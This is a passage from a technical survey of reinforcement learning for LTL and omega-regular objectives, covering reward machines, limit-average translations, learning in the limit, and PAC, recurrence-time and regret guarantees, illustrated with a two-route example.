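This works because a single event confirms F goal or refutes G ¬trap, and the reward can stay fixed from then on. No single event confirms or refutes GF goal. The obvious reward, 1 per visit to the goal, ranks the routes in the two-route example correctly, giving the slow route an average of 0.2 and the fast route an average of 0. But it fails if the alternative to the slow route is a gamble that leads half the time to a loop with a visit at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The gamble earns 0.5 on average, so an agent that maximises the average takes it and fails half the time, although the slow route always satisfies GF goal.

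### Why labels alone are not enough

A reward with some memory could correct this example by giving 1 at each visit and at each of the next 99 steps, so that the slow route earns the full average of 1. But a loop with one visit every 1,000 steps would then earn only 0.1 on average, and a gamble with more than a 0.1 probability of leading to constant visits would beat it.

Alur and colleagues prove that for every reward machine that has finitely many memory states and reads only the label of each new state, some environment has a policy that maximises the average reward but not the probability of GF goal. They scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and then analyse cycles in the machine's memory.

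1. Call a cycle positive if every label on it is "goal", and negative if none is. An environment can offer a choice between two routes that drive the machine round a positive and a negative cycle forever. Only the first route satisfies GF goal, so the positive cycle must have the higher average reward. A finite machine has finitely many cycles, so every positive cycle beats every negative one by at least some gap d > 0.
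2. Take a set of memory states that the machine can never leave and in which it can get from any state to any other. Feeding it labels without "goal" eventually makes it repeat a memory state u, which gives a negative cycle of some length k. From u, one "goal" label followed by suitable further labels brings it back to u in k′ steps.
3. Build a loop that goes round the negative cycle m times and then makes this detour once. An agent in the loop visits the goal on every lap, so it satisfies GF goal with certainty. Its average reward exceeds that of the negative cycle by at most k′/(mk + k′), which is below d/2 for large m.
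4. Offer a gamble as the alternative. With probability p it leads to a positive cycle, and otherwise to a dead state. If p is below 1 but close enough to it, the gamble earns more than the loop, although it satisfies GF goal only with probability p.

The loop has to be long compared with the machine's memory, so the environment depends on the machine. Alur and colleagues therefore leave open whether a designer who knows the states and actions could build a suitable machine for each environment.

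### Reward machines

In the general definition, a reward machine's rewards and memory updates can depend on the agent's states and actions, not only on labels. The machine has a finite set U of memory states, a starting memory state u₀, an update rule δ_u and a reward rule δ_r. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the machine in memory state u gives the reward δ_r(u, s, a, s′) and moves to memory state δ_u(u, s, a, s′). A reward machine with a single memory state is an ordinary reward function.

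*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that some memory is necessary, using the example of the car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. On the road, the car can keep driving or go to the station and return. A successful car drives on forever after its one visit, so its average reward equals the reward for one step of driving. A car that never visits the station has the same average. Any memoryless reward function that makes success optimal therefore also makes this failure optimal, even if the designer knows the environment completely.

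A machine that counts the visits solves the problem by paying 1 per step on the road after exactly one visit and nothing otherwise.

The objective of visiting the petrol station once depends on the past, but memory can also be needed for objectives that do not. In the paper's second example, an agent has to visit either of two states infinitely often. Action a leads to one of these states forever with probability p₁ and otherwise fails. Action b leaves the agent where it is with probability p₂, and otherwise takes it to the other state and back.

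If p₁ = p₂ = 1, only a succeeds, so staying forever in the state reached by a must earn more per step than waiting under b. When both probabilities are slightly below 1, the averages hardly change and a still earns more, but now only b is certain to succeed. An ordinary reward function therefore cannot work for all transition probabilities, because it gives the same reward for waiting whether or not a visit will ever follow.

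### Paying only for a commitment

The paper's main theorem is that an optimality-preserving translation from LTL to limit-average reward exists if the reward comes from a machine that records which transitions have occurred. The theorem applies to all ω-regular objectives, the class that Büchi automata can express, which includes all of LTL.

The construction is easier to follow if the designer already knows which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities. The designer forms the product of the environment and a deterministic Rabin automaton, and finds the accepting end components, in which an agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1. A reward of 1 for every step in such a component can go to an agent that fails to satisfy the formula. Suppose an agent can either stay in an ordinary state or go to the goal and back. The two states together form an accepting end component,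 so an agent that never goes to the goal would still earn 1 at every step.

To prevent this, the designer chooses accepting components with exactly one action per state. Every accepting end component contains one of these, because we can keep removing surplus actions while preserving a path to an accepting state. An agent in a chosen component earns 1 per step until it deviates from the prescribed actions, after which it earns 0 forever.

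An agent that keeps to the prescribed actions visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1, and so satisfies the formula. The reward no longer depends on how frequent the visits are. In the two-route example, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each of the slow loop's five steps, and would still receive 1 per step if the loop had five million steps.

The designer usually doesn't know which transitions are possible. The full construction therefore stores the set E of product transitions that have occurred so far, and applies the rule above as if E were complete. It also stores a flag, which switches off when the agent deviates from the prescribed action. The agent gets no reward while the flag is off. The flag switches on again when a transition not yet in E occurs, because the earlier choice of components may have been wrong.

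On the slow route, the agent receives no reward for the first six steps, because the loop is complete only when the agent first leaves its goal state. From then on it receives a reward of 1 at every step, so its long-run average reward is 1.

On the fast route, the agent starts receiving rewards once it has made a transition from the fast goal state back to that state, because the recorded transitions then make the state look like a good component. When the route breaks, the new transition shows that the agent could not guarantee staying there, and the rewards stop permanently. For b = 0.001, the agent collects a total reward of about 998 on average before this happens, but a finite total does not affect the long-run average, which is 0. If b were exactly 0, the route would never break and the average would correctly be 1.

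The proof rests on two inequalities.

- No policy has an average reward above its satisfaction probability. Each run has an average of 0 or 1, apart from events of probability zero. If the average is 1, the agent repeats the prescribed actions of one apparent component forever. With probability 1 every possible outcome of those actions then occurs, so any way out would have appeared in the record.
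- For every policy, some policy has an average reward at least as high as the first policy's satisfaction probability. It copies the first policy until it reaches a real accepting component with one action per state, and then takes the prescribed actions forever.

The highest average reward therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and any policy that attains the highest average reward also attains the highest satisfaction probability. A policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability, so the translation is robust in Alur and colleagues' sense. This does not contradict their theorem ruling out robust reductions, which covers only reductions to robust targets, such as discounted reward. Limit-average reward is not a robust target.

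The translation is also consistent with the result on machines that read only labels. That result shows that for any such machine, fixed in advance, there is an environment in which it fails. Here the designer builds the machine for a given set of states and actions, and the machine reads transitions.

The machine can be very large. Even in the two-route example, with eight environment states, two automaton states and two actions, the designer has to allow for up to 256 product transitions, and hence 2²⁵⁶ possible records. A program can store the current record in 256 bits, but an algorithm that keeps a separate estimate for each combination of environment state and memory state may need exponentially many estimates. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

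### Learning by raising the discount factor in stages

Most algorithms for average reward assume that the agent can return from any state to any other. This assumption fails here, because the record of transitions can only grow. The same paper therefore gives its own algorithm, which uses discounted reward as a tool. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it runs a standard PAC algorithm with these settings:

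- discount factor 1 − 1/k
- accuracy 1/k
- probability of failure at most 1/k²

Each stage outputs a memoryless policy for the environment combined with the machine. With probability 1, all but finitely many of these policies are optimal for the average reward, and therefore for the formula.

To see why, let Δ be the gap between the best and second-best average rewards among deterministic memoryless policies. There are finitely many such policies, so Δ is positive unless all are equally good, in which case there is nothing to prove.

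1. As γ approaches 1, (1 − γ) times a policy's discounted reward approaches its average reward. From some stage on, the two differ by at most Δ/4 for every policy.
2. If a stage succeeds, the scaled discounted reward of its policy is also within Δ/4 of the best, once k is large enough.
3. The policy's average reward is then at most ¾Δ below the best. No suboptimal policy comes that close, so the policy is optimal. (The paper's appendix prints 4/3 instead of 3/4, which must be a slip, since a bound above Δ would prove nothing.)
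4. The failure probabilities 1/k² add up to about 1.64. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a finite sum means that only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1.

The paper's own proof also uses Blackwell optimality, which dates to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ above some threshold. Every finite MDP has a memoryless Blackwell optimal policy, which is also optimal for the limit average. This alone does not give a learning algorithm, because the threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities and a learner finds only approximately optimal policies in finite time. The stages address both problems by increasing γ and reducing the error.

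The next table shows the two routes' discounted rewards from the machine, multiplied by 1 − γ:

| Stage k | γ | Slow route | Fast route, b = 0.001 | Fast route, b = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.801 | 0.810 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.890 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.498 | 0.997 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9994 | 0.091 | 0.990 |

For b = 0.001, every successful stage from the 65th on returns the slow route. For b = 0.000001, this takes about 2,000 stages. Until then, the output may look stable while it is wrong, so a learner cannot conclude that an answer is final even after receiving it 1,000 times in a row.

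No stopping rule can fix this, for the same reason that no fixed number of samples is enough. If a rule always stops eventually, even when neither route ever breaks, then one route can have a break probability so small that the learner almost certainly stops before observing a break.

Learning in the limit can also use the ordinary product rather than the exponentially large machine. The same stages would work with the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues, for example 1 − 1/k at accepting states and 1 − 1/k² elsewhere. As k grows, each policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability, so the argument above applies with satisfaction probability in place of average reward. The machine's advantage is that its reward is correct without any parameter, so any future algorithm for general average-reward problems could use it directly.

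The paper contains no experiments. It suggests that a practical version should reuse the estimates from earlier stages instead of starting each stage afresh.

### Which open problems this settles

Alur and colleagues ended with four open problems, and the paper states that it resolves the first and the fourth.

| Open problem | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Does LTL have an optimality-preserving translation to limit-average reward machines? | Yes |
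| 2. Does LTL have an optimality-preserving step-wise reduction to limit-average or discounted reward? | Yes for limit-average reward, by combining two known results |
| 3. Does LTL have a robust reduction to discounted reward if one new step may take any number of original steps? | Not addressed |
| 4. Can an algorithm learn LTL objectives in the limit? | Yes |

The answer to the first problem needs a small qualification. Alur and colleagues define a reward machine as one that updates its memory using only the next state. The new machine also has to record the action, so it belongs to a slightly wider class.

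A solution to the second problem follows from the paper's translation, though the paper does not claim to solve it. Alur and colleagues show that forming the product of an environment and a reward machine is a step-wise reduction that preserves optimal policies, for both limit-average and discounted reward. We can therefore translate the formula into a reward machine and form its product with the environment, which gives a larger MDP with an ordinary reward function.

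The difference between the two definitions doesn't matter here, because the new state in a step-wise reduction may depend on the old state, the action and the next environment state, which is all the information needed to maintain the record. Every policy in the larger MDP has the same average reward as the corresponding policy in the original, so the reduction preserves optimality.

For discounted reward, the earlier sequence of environments with a gamble and a patient action already gives a negative answer.

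### Environments without dead ends

The exponentially large record is unnecessary if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) proposed an average-reward method for this setting, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) extended it. Both papers address continuing tasks, in which the agent learns during a single run and is never reset to the start.

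They assume that the environment is communicating, which means that from every state some policy can reach every other state. They also require the formula to be an absolute liveness property, which means that a run that satisfies it still does after we add any finite sequence at the front. F goal, GF goal and FG goal are absolute liveness properties, but G ¬trap is not, because the added steps could enter the trap.

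Under these two assumptions, the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. A reward of 1 per accepting transition is then much safer than before, because frequent visits can no longer make up for a lower chance of success. If the best average reward is positive, an optimal memoryless policy on the product keeps making accepting transitions in every recurrent class it reaches.

The two-route example is not communicating, because the agent cannot leave the broken state. If a repair could return the agent from that state to the start in one step, an agent that always chose the fast route would visit the goal on about 1,000 of every 1,001 steps, since the start is also a goal state. On the slow route, it would visit the goal on one step in five. An agent that maximises average reward would therefore take the fast route, which would now be correct because both routes would satisfy GF goal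 with probability 1.

The automaton can reintroduce dead ends. For the formula FG goal ∨ FG ¬goal, it may have to commit irreversibly to one half of the formula. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the automaton to its initial state but incurs a penalty. Finitely many resets are harmless for an absolute liveness formula, but the penalty has to be high enough to deter the agent from resetting forever.

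For example, take the formula GF goal ∧ FG ¬trap and an agent that can switch between two loops. The first loop visits the goal every ten steps and never enters the trap, for an average reward of 0.1. The second visits the goal 800 times and enters the trap once in each lap of 1,000 steps. If the agent resets the automaton after every trap, the second loop has a higher average reward unless the penalty for a reset is at least about 700. Longer laps would require a larger penalty. So a suitable penalty exists for every environment, but the designer again needs to know something about the environment to choose it.

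This difficulty does not arise for GF goal alone. The label of the current state determines the state of the formula's two-state automaton, so the product is communicating without resets.

To learn a policy, Kazemi and colleagues use an existing algorithm called differential Q-learning, which needs no discount factor. After receiving a reward r on the way from s to s′, it computes the error

r − r̄ + (highest estimate in s′) − (estimate for the action taken in s),

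where r̄ is its current estimate of the best average reward. It then adjusts both r̄ and the estimate for the action in proportion to this error. For a low enough reset reward, and under the algorithm's usual conditions on step sizes and exploration, it converges to a policy with the highest satisfaction probability. In their experiments it did so reliably without resetting the environment, including on tasks where earlier methods failed because the product was not communicating.

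The later paper also considers an agent that must maximise a second reward while satisfying the formula. Suppose it earns 1 per step in an ordinary state and nothing at the goal or on the way there and back. If it visits the goal after every k ordinary steps, it satisfies GF goal and earns k/(k + 2) on average, which is 0.99 for k = 198. It can reach an average of exactly 1 by making each gap between visits longer than the last, but this takes infinite memory. These increasingly rare visits still satisfy GF goal but do not lower the long-run average.

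Kazemi and colleagues get arbitrarily close to the best average reward with finite memory. At each step, their reward machine switches with a small probability into a mode where every reward is lower than any ordinary reward. The agent can leave this mode without a penalty only by making an accepting transition.

### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues learn in the limit without translating the objective into rewards. They consider only the objective of reaching a target, and build on the fact that PAC learning is possible when the learner knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.

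Their algorithm guesses this bound. In stage k it assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, and sets both the permitted error and failure probability to 2⁻ᵏ. It simulates the environment, estimates the transition probabilities from all the data so far, and computes lower and upper bounds on the highest probability of reaching the target. It then outputs the best policy for the estimated model.

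Once 2⁻ᵏ is below the smallest actual probability, the guess is correct and the PAC guarantee applies. Once 2⁻ᵏ is also below the gap between the best policies and all others, every successful stage returns an optimal policy. The failure probabilities again have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

They also derive a lower bound on this gap. If the transition probabilities out of each state under each action are fractions with a common denominator of at most D, the values of two deterministic memoryless policies are either equal or differ by at least

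(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

We can turn the two-route example into such a task by making the slow loop the target. With b = 0.001, the actual gap is 1 and the smallest probability is 0.001, so the guarantee holds from stage 10 on. The general formula gives a gap of about 10⁻¹¹⁰, with which the guarantee would start at around stage 367.

The proof also requires a huge number of simulated runs. It guarantees only that the rarest transition appears in a given run with probability at least (μ · 2⁻ᵏ/|A|)^|S|, where μ is the probability of choosing a random action. For eight states, two actions, μ = 1/2 and k = 10, this bound is 2⁻⁹⁶, so the proof requires more than 10²⁸ runs.

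In practice the algorithm does far better. Palasamudram and colleagues tested an implementation with practical adjustments on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each. In the median case, the learned policy's success probability settled at stage 2. In a benchmark based on the dining philosophers problem, the computed bounds began to converge only around stage 16, so for many stages the learner had a good policy but no evidence that it was good. Some of the tasks are weak tests of learning. In one, for example, even the best policy has success probability 0, so every policy is optimal.

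*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that the values of its policies converge to the best value and that the policies are exactly optimal from some stage on. Palasamudram and colleagues credit it only with the convergence and describe their own guarantee as stronger. The two properties are equivalent when an algorithm chooses among finitely many policies, since their values cannot approach the best value without eventually equalling it. The advance in Palasamudram and colleagues' result is that the stage depends on the smallest probability and the gap between policies, rather than on how fast discounted values approach their averages.

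They also argue that an algorithm for reachability yields one for all of LTL, because satisfying a formula amounts to reaching a good end component. A learner must also revise the target set along with its other estimates. Whether the fast goal state belongs to that set depends on whether b is exactly 0, which no finite amount of data can confirm. If the learner keeps exploring, it eventually observes every possible transition and has the right target from then on, but again it cannot tell when it has reached that point.

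## Learning guarantees that need facts about the environment

A learner that starts with no information about the transition probabilities can converge to an optimal policy, but it cannot determine when it has found one. It can do so if it is given a suitable fact in advance, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability. The formula stays the same, but the number of samples may depend on this fact as well as on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Such guarantees do not contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because its proof relies on environments with arbitrarily small transition probabilities.

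### A lower bound on the transition probabilities

Let p_min be the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment, and suppose the designer knows that it is at least 0.01. If an action can lead to a certain state, n tries of that action miss the transition with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is about 298.1, this probability falls below 0.05 at n = 299. So 299 tries without seeing a transition rule it out with 95% confidence. For other values, the number of tries has to be at least

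ln δ / ln(1 − p_min).

For a GF goal, the learner lacks information about which transitions are possible, and the good end components depend only on this. Once the learner knows these components, small enough errors in the estimated probabilities do little harm.

In the two-route example with a known bound of 0.001, the learner needs 2,995 visits to the fast goal state. If b = 0.001, it observes a break during those visits with probability 95%. But if the designer is mistaken and b is one in a million, the learner observes no break with probability 99.7%. It then treats the fast state as a good end component, and the data contain no evidence of the error.

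Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, use this reasoning to check an LTL formula under a fixed policy. Their method watches a run until it seems to be stuck in a set of states. If any state in the set has an exit, a run that has visited every state k times without leaving has missed that exit at least k times. The probability of this is at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ, however large the set is. With p_min = 0.001, the slow loop needs about 3,000 laps, or 15,000 steps, for 95% confidence. A run can enter several sets that only seem inescapable before it reaches the final one, so the method raises k with each new candidate to keep the total error small.

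Finding a policy is harder than checking one. In *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014), Tomáš Brázdil and co-authors proposed a learning algorithm with a PAC guarantee. The algorithm collects a large batch of samples for an action before it changes that action's estimated value. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019), Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger calculated how large the batches must be. For a standard benchmark with 272 states, the algorithm needs about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update. For comparison, the universe is about 10²⁶ nanoseconds old.

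### Policies with an error estimate

Ashok and colleagues make the same assumption about p_min but reuse the data much better. Their algorithm for reachability counts how often each action leads to each state and uses these counts to compute lower and upper bounds on the maximum probability of reaching the goal. A user can stop it at any time and get an interval that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

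In their illustration, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5. After five tries, the learner has seen the goal once and the dead end four times. For an error probability of 0.1, the margin around an observed frequency is

√( ln(1/0.1) / (2 · 5) ) ≈ 0.48.

The dead end therefore has probability at least 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32, so the action reaches the goal with probability at most 0.68. The lower bound is still 0. After 500 tries, the margin is below 0.05 and the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The learner also has to establish that the dead end is one, using the test based on p_min.

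In 30-minute tests on each of 16 benchmarks, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on six and had a vacuous width of 1 on five. When the algorithm was also given the number of different states each action can lead to, the interval was narrower than 0.01 on 15 of the 16. With this information, the learner can stop searching for new transitions once it has seen them all.

A vacuous interval is not evidence that the policy is bad. For example, the dining philosophers problem was among the five failures, but Palasamudram and colleagues' learner quickly found a good policy for a version of it.

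For F goal, a learner can get a useful lower bound even without knowing p_min, because the probability of reaching the goal within 1,000 steps never exceeds the probability of reaching it eventually. For GF goal, it has no such bound. In the two-route example, any finite set of samples could have missed a transition of probability 10⁻¹² from every state to the broken one, which would make the best satisfaction probability 0, or a transition of the same probability from the broken state back to the start, which would make it 1. Without an assumption that excludes both, the only safe interval is [0, 1].

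### Known structure and mixing time

The structure of an MDP is the list of its possible transitions, without their probabilities. A designer who knows the structure can compute the good end components before collecting any data. In the two-route example, this is enough to determine which route to take, whatever b is.

In general, the learner must also know how long each run should last. Fu and Topcu (2014) use a mixing time for this in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*. For a given policy, the mixing time is the smallest T such that, from every state, the probability of reaching a good end component within T steps is within ε of the probability of ever reaching one. If the only route to such a component opens with probability 0.001 at each step, the mixing time for ε = 0.1 is about 2,300 steps.

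Their algorithm is given an upper bound on the mixing time of the optimal policy. It follows R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2003, and treats every state with too few samples as if reaching it satisfied the formula. The best T-step policy in this optimistic model either does nearly as well as possible in the real environment or has a good chance of visiting an undersampled state. The second case can occur only a limited number of times. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's chance of reaching a good end component within T steps is within 3ε of the best satisfaction probability. The number of steps is polynomial in the sizes of the MDP and the automaton, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

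Fu and Topcu tested this on an eight-state MDP with a recurring goal, where even the best policy succeeds only 22.4% of the time. For an accuracy of 0.01 and T = 15, the algorithm took 274,968 steps, although its policy was already optimal about 70,000 steps earlier. For an accuracy of 0.05, it took 55,321 steps and returned a policy only 0.004 worse than the best.

They argue that the learner has found the whole structure once it has sampled every state often enough, but the samples can still miss a very rare transition. In the two-route example, the optimal policy has a mixing time of one step because the agent enters the slow loop immediately. The mixing time is also one step in the reversed environment, where only the slow loop can break. Knowing the mixing time therefore does not help the learner tell the two environments apart, and the guarantee also requires it to know the structure.

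Sometimes the designer knows where each action can lead. In Fu and Topcu's second test, a robot patrols a 10 × 10 grid with pavement, grass, gravel and sand. When it tries to move north, it may slip to the northwest or northeast cell. The map shows where the robot can end up, and only the probability of slipping on each surface is unknown.

### Recurrence time

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) replaces both facts with a single number, the ε-recurrence time. Under a fixed memoryless policy, with probability 1, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and visits every state in that set infinitely often. The ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T has visited every state in such a set twice.

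The first visits show which states belong to the set, and the second visits show that the run returns to them. A run of length T therefore reveals its permanent pattern with probability at least 1 − ε. If that pattern contains a goal state, the infinite run satisfies GF goal. To estimate a policy's satisfaction probability, one can sample many runs of this length and count those whose pattern contains a goal state. With ε = δ = 0.05, 738 runs give an estimate within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence.

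On the slow route, the agent has gone round the loop twice after about ten steps. If the loop had five million steps, the recurrence time would be about ten million. In this sense, the recurrence time measures how long it takes to see that a policy meets a recurring goal. It can overstate this delay because it includes the time needed to reach every state in the final set. An agent that is at the goal on almost every step still has a long recurrence time if it makes rare detours to other states.

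The recurrence time of an MDP is the largest recurrence time among its deterministic memoryless policies. In the two-route example, it is longer than the slow loop alone would suggest. The only final set on the fast route is the broken state, and for ε = 0.1 and b = 0.001, the agent needs about 2,300 steps to reach it with probability 0.9. The MDP's recurrence time is therefore set by the fast route, even though taking it is the wrong policy. This is why the recurrence time is enough for a guarantee, unlike the mixing time of the optimal policy.

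| Quantity, with ε = 0.1 | b = 0.001 | b = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest transition probability | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Mixing time of the optimal policy | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrence time of the MDP | about 2,300 | about 2.3 million |

The algorithm, called ω-PAC, also builds on R-max:

1. It keeps a count for every pair of a state and an action. A pair becomes known after k samples.
2. It builds a model with the observed frequencies for known pairs. Every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state where the formula is satisfied.
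3. It computes an optimal policy for this model and runs it in the real environment for T steps from the start.
4. It updates the counts and repeats. It stops when the policy can reach only states whose actions are all known within T steps in the model.

The optimism in the second step leads the agent to try actions it has rarely tried. Because k is large, the known frequencies are within ε/(|S|T) of the true probabilities with high confidence. Over T steps, these errors change the probability of any outcome by at most ε.

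For this accuracy, k has to be about

|S|²T² / (2ε²) · ln(2|S||A|/δ).

The returned policy is then within 6ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. Perez and colleagues also show that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of steps during which the current policy is more than 9ε from optimal is at most of the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The bound is polynomial but very large. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 in the two-route example with b = 0.001 requires ε = 1/60, which raises T to about 4,100. With δ = 0.05, k is about 12 trillion samples for each state and action, whereas a few thousand visits to the fast state are usually enough to see a break.

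Perez and colleagues ran the algorithm on two small examples. The first is a grid with a trap, where the agent has to visit two cells again and again. A move goes in each of two directions with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.2. The product has 12 states and four actions, and T is 19 for ε = 0.05. The prescribed k is about 71 million, and the program took about 40 minutes. The algorithm returned an optimal policy in every run they observed, although with these settings the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.3.

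The second example is a chain of eight states. In each state, the agent can move on or try to jump to a state where the formula is satisfied, and the jump succeeds less often further along the chain. In tests with 20 runs for each of several values of k, a value far below the prescribed one was typically enough. Both examples suggest that the constants in the proof are much too conservative. Neither shows how the algorithm performs when failures are rare, since T was below 20 in both.

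### Expected time to the target

A more recent assumption concerns only the average time to succeed. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, extend the expected conditional distance from MDPs to two-player games. In an MDP, this distance is the average number of steps to the target, counting only the runs that arrive, under the fastest of the policies that reach the target with the highest probability.

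If this distance is at most L, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction ε of successful runs take more than L/ε steps. The learner can therefore set a deadline of 2(L + 1)/ε steps and treat the task as finitary. For a patient action that reaches the goal with probability 0.001 per step, L is 1,000, and the deadline for ε = 0.1 is 20,020 steps.

The result covers games in which the players do not share what they observe or use a common algorithm. (They still have to cooperate during learning, because an opponent could otherwise hide its best moves.) The number of samples is at most of the order of

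|S|³ |A| L⁷ / ε¹⁰,

again ignoring logarithmic factors. For four states, two actions, L = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10³³. The dependence on L is polynomial, but the bound is useful in practice only when L is very small.

For a recurring goal, the target would be the set of good end components, and the learner would have to know that set in advance. The distance to it is one step in both the two-route example and its reversed version, so knowing the distance leaves the same gap as knowing the mixing time.

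### Regret

A PAC guarantee concerns the policy at the end of learning, and says little about how many failures occur on the way. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead bound the total loss during learning. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and vₖ that of the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

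R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

An algorithm is called regret-free if its average loss per episode, R(K)/K, approaches 0 as the number of episodes K grows. The paper's algorithm has regret R(K) of order √K, up to logarithmic factors. If the regret were exactly √K, the average loss would be 0.1 after 100 episodes and 0.01 after 10,000. A user can stop when the bound on the average loss is low enough.

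The algorithm needs a lower bound on p_min. It first learns the structure by finding a way to reach each state and trying every action there until it can rule out unseen transitions. It then computes the good end components and treats them as a target. In each episode, it picks the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data and follows the best policy for them. If the agent enters a component where it can no longer succeed, it returns to the start. Each episode has a deadline, and the deadlines grow slowly enough to limit the total loss.

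Majumdar and colleagues' bound for the first stage contains powers of (1/p_min)^|S|, so it grows exponentially with the number of states, although they call the stage polynomial. For the two-route example with b = 0.001, the bound exceeds 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The regret bound for the second stage is also loose. With eight states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and a deadline of only ten steps, its largest term does not bring the guaranteed average loss below 0.1 until about 1.8 billion episodes. In a grid world, their algorithm converged in fewer episodes than the one by Perez and colleagues. The task was to reach a goal while avoiding bad cells, so the experiment did not test a recurring goal.

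Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free algorithm may use bad policies infinitely often. For example, it could fail completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and its regret after K episodes would still be only about √K. Their own algorithm eventually uses only optimal policies but, unlike a regret bound, convergence in the limit does not limit the loss after a given number of episodes.

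### Who could know these quantities

The assumed quantity may be as hard to find as the policy. Ashok and colleagues consider mixing time at least as hard to compute as the answer itself. The problem is worse for p_min if the learner has only samples, since no finite number of them can rule out an even rarer transition.

One can calculate the other quantities from p_min, but the results are poor. Perez and colleagues prove that the recurrence time is at most

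2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the two-route example with b = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this gives about 5 × 10²⁵ steps instead of 2,300. Asadi and colleagues give a similar exponential bound for the expected conditional distance and leave better estimates to future work. Fu and Topcu suggest starting with T = 1 and raising it gradually, but the learner then cannot tell when T is large enough.

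But this knowledge need not come from samples. Daca and colleagues point out that the rates of chemical reactions are often known. One can read off the smallest probability from a model written in the language of PRISM, a widely used verification tool, without constructing the full set of states. The same is true of many simulators, because their programmers chose the probabilities.

This reply is convincing for simulators and for systems with well-understood physics. It is weaker for a machine in the open world, where a bound of 0.01 means that every possible failure of an action has at least a 1% chance of occurring each time the action is tried. Engineers usually worry about much rarer failures. A guarantee obtained in a simulator also applies only to that simulator. LTL formulas are generally not robust, so a single rare transition that the simulator omits can change the probability of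 success from 1 to 0.

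## Which objectives can be learned: the continuity test

A learner needs facts about the environment to get a guarantee for the objective GF goal, but not for discounted reward, finitary formulas or strictly discounted LTL. In 2023, Yang and colleagues published a condition that explains this difference. The condition depends only on how an objective scores runs, so one can check it without considering any environment, policy or algorithm.

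An objective f is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that

|f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ ε for all runs w and w′ that agree on their first H steps.

Whatever happens after step H can then change the score by at most ε. The horizon H may depend on ε but not on the run.

Discounted reward has this property. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ puts scores between 0 and 1 too. All rewards from step H onwards then add at most γᴴ to the score. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a horizon of 459 steps is enough.

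GF goal fails the continuity test at every run. After any first H steps, the agent may still visit the goal infinitely often and score 1, or never visit it again and score 0. F goal fails only at runs that never visit the goal, because a single visit fixes the score at 1. It still fails the test overall, since failing at one run is enough.

### Truncate, then learn

Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. The learner works as follows:

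1. Take the horizon H that belongs to an accuracy of ε/3.
2. Replace the objective by one that looks only at the first H steps. It scores each run as if one fixed state and action repeated forever afterwards. This changes the score of any run by at most ε/3.
3. Build an environment whose states are histories of up to H steps. The only reward arrives at step H and equals the truncated score.
4. Use ORLC, the algorithm that also learns finitary formulas, to find a policy within ε/3 of the best for this finite task.

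The truncation can overrate the returned policy by ε/3 and underrate the best policy by ε/3. Together with the learner's own error, the total loss is at most ε. (The paper counts two of these three errors and uses ε/2, which does not affect the theorem.)

The choice of H does not depend on the transition probabilities, so neither does the number of samples. That number can still be enormous, since eight states, two actions and H = 459 give more than 10⁵⁵² possible histories. The theorem therefore determines whether an objective is learnable, but not how quickly it can be learned. Far more efficient algorithms exist for discounted reward.

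Truncation also makes every uniformly continuous objective robust, for the same reason as discounted reward, although the paper does not mention this.

This robustness is a drawback for recurring goals. In the two-route example with b = 0.000001, the fast route is certain to fail eventually, but the probability that it breaks within 459 steps is below 0.05%. Any objective with scores between 0 and 1 and a horizon of 459 steps for ε = 0.01 therefore gives the fast route a score within 0.011 of the score for staying at the goal forever.

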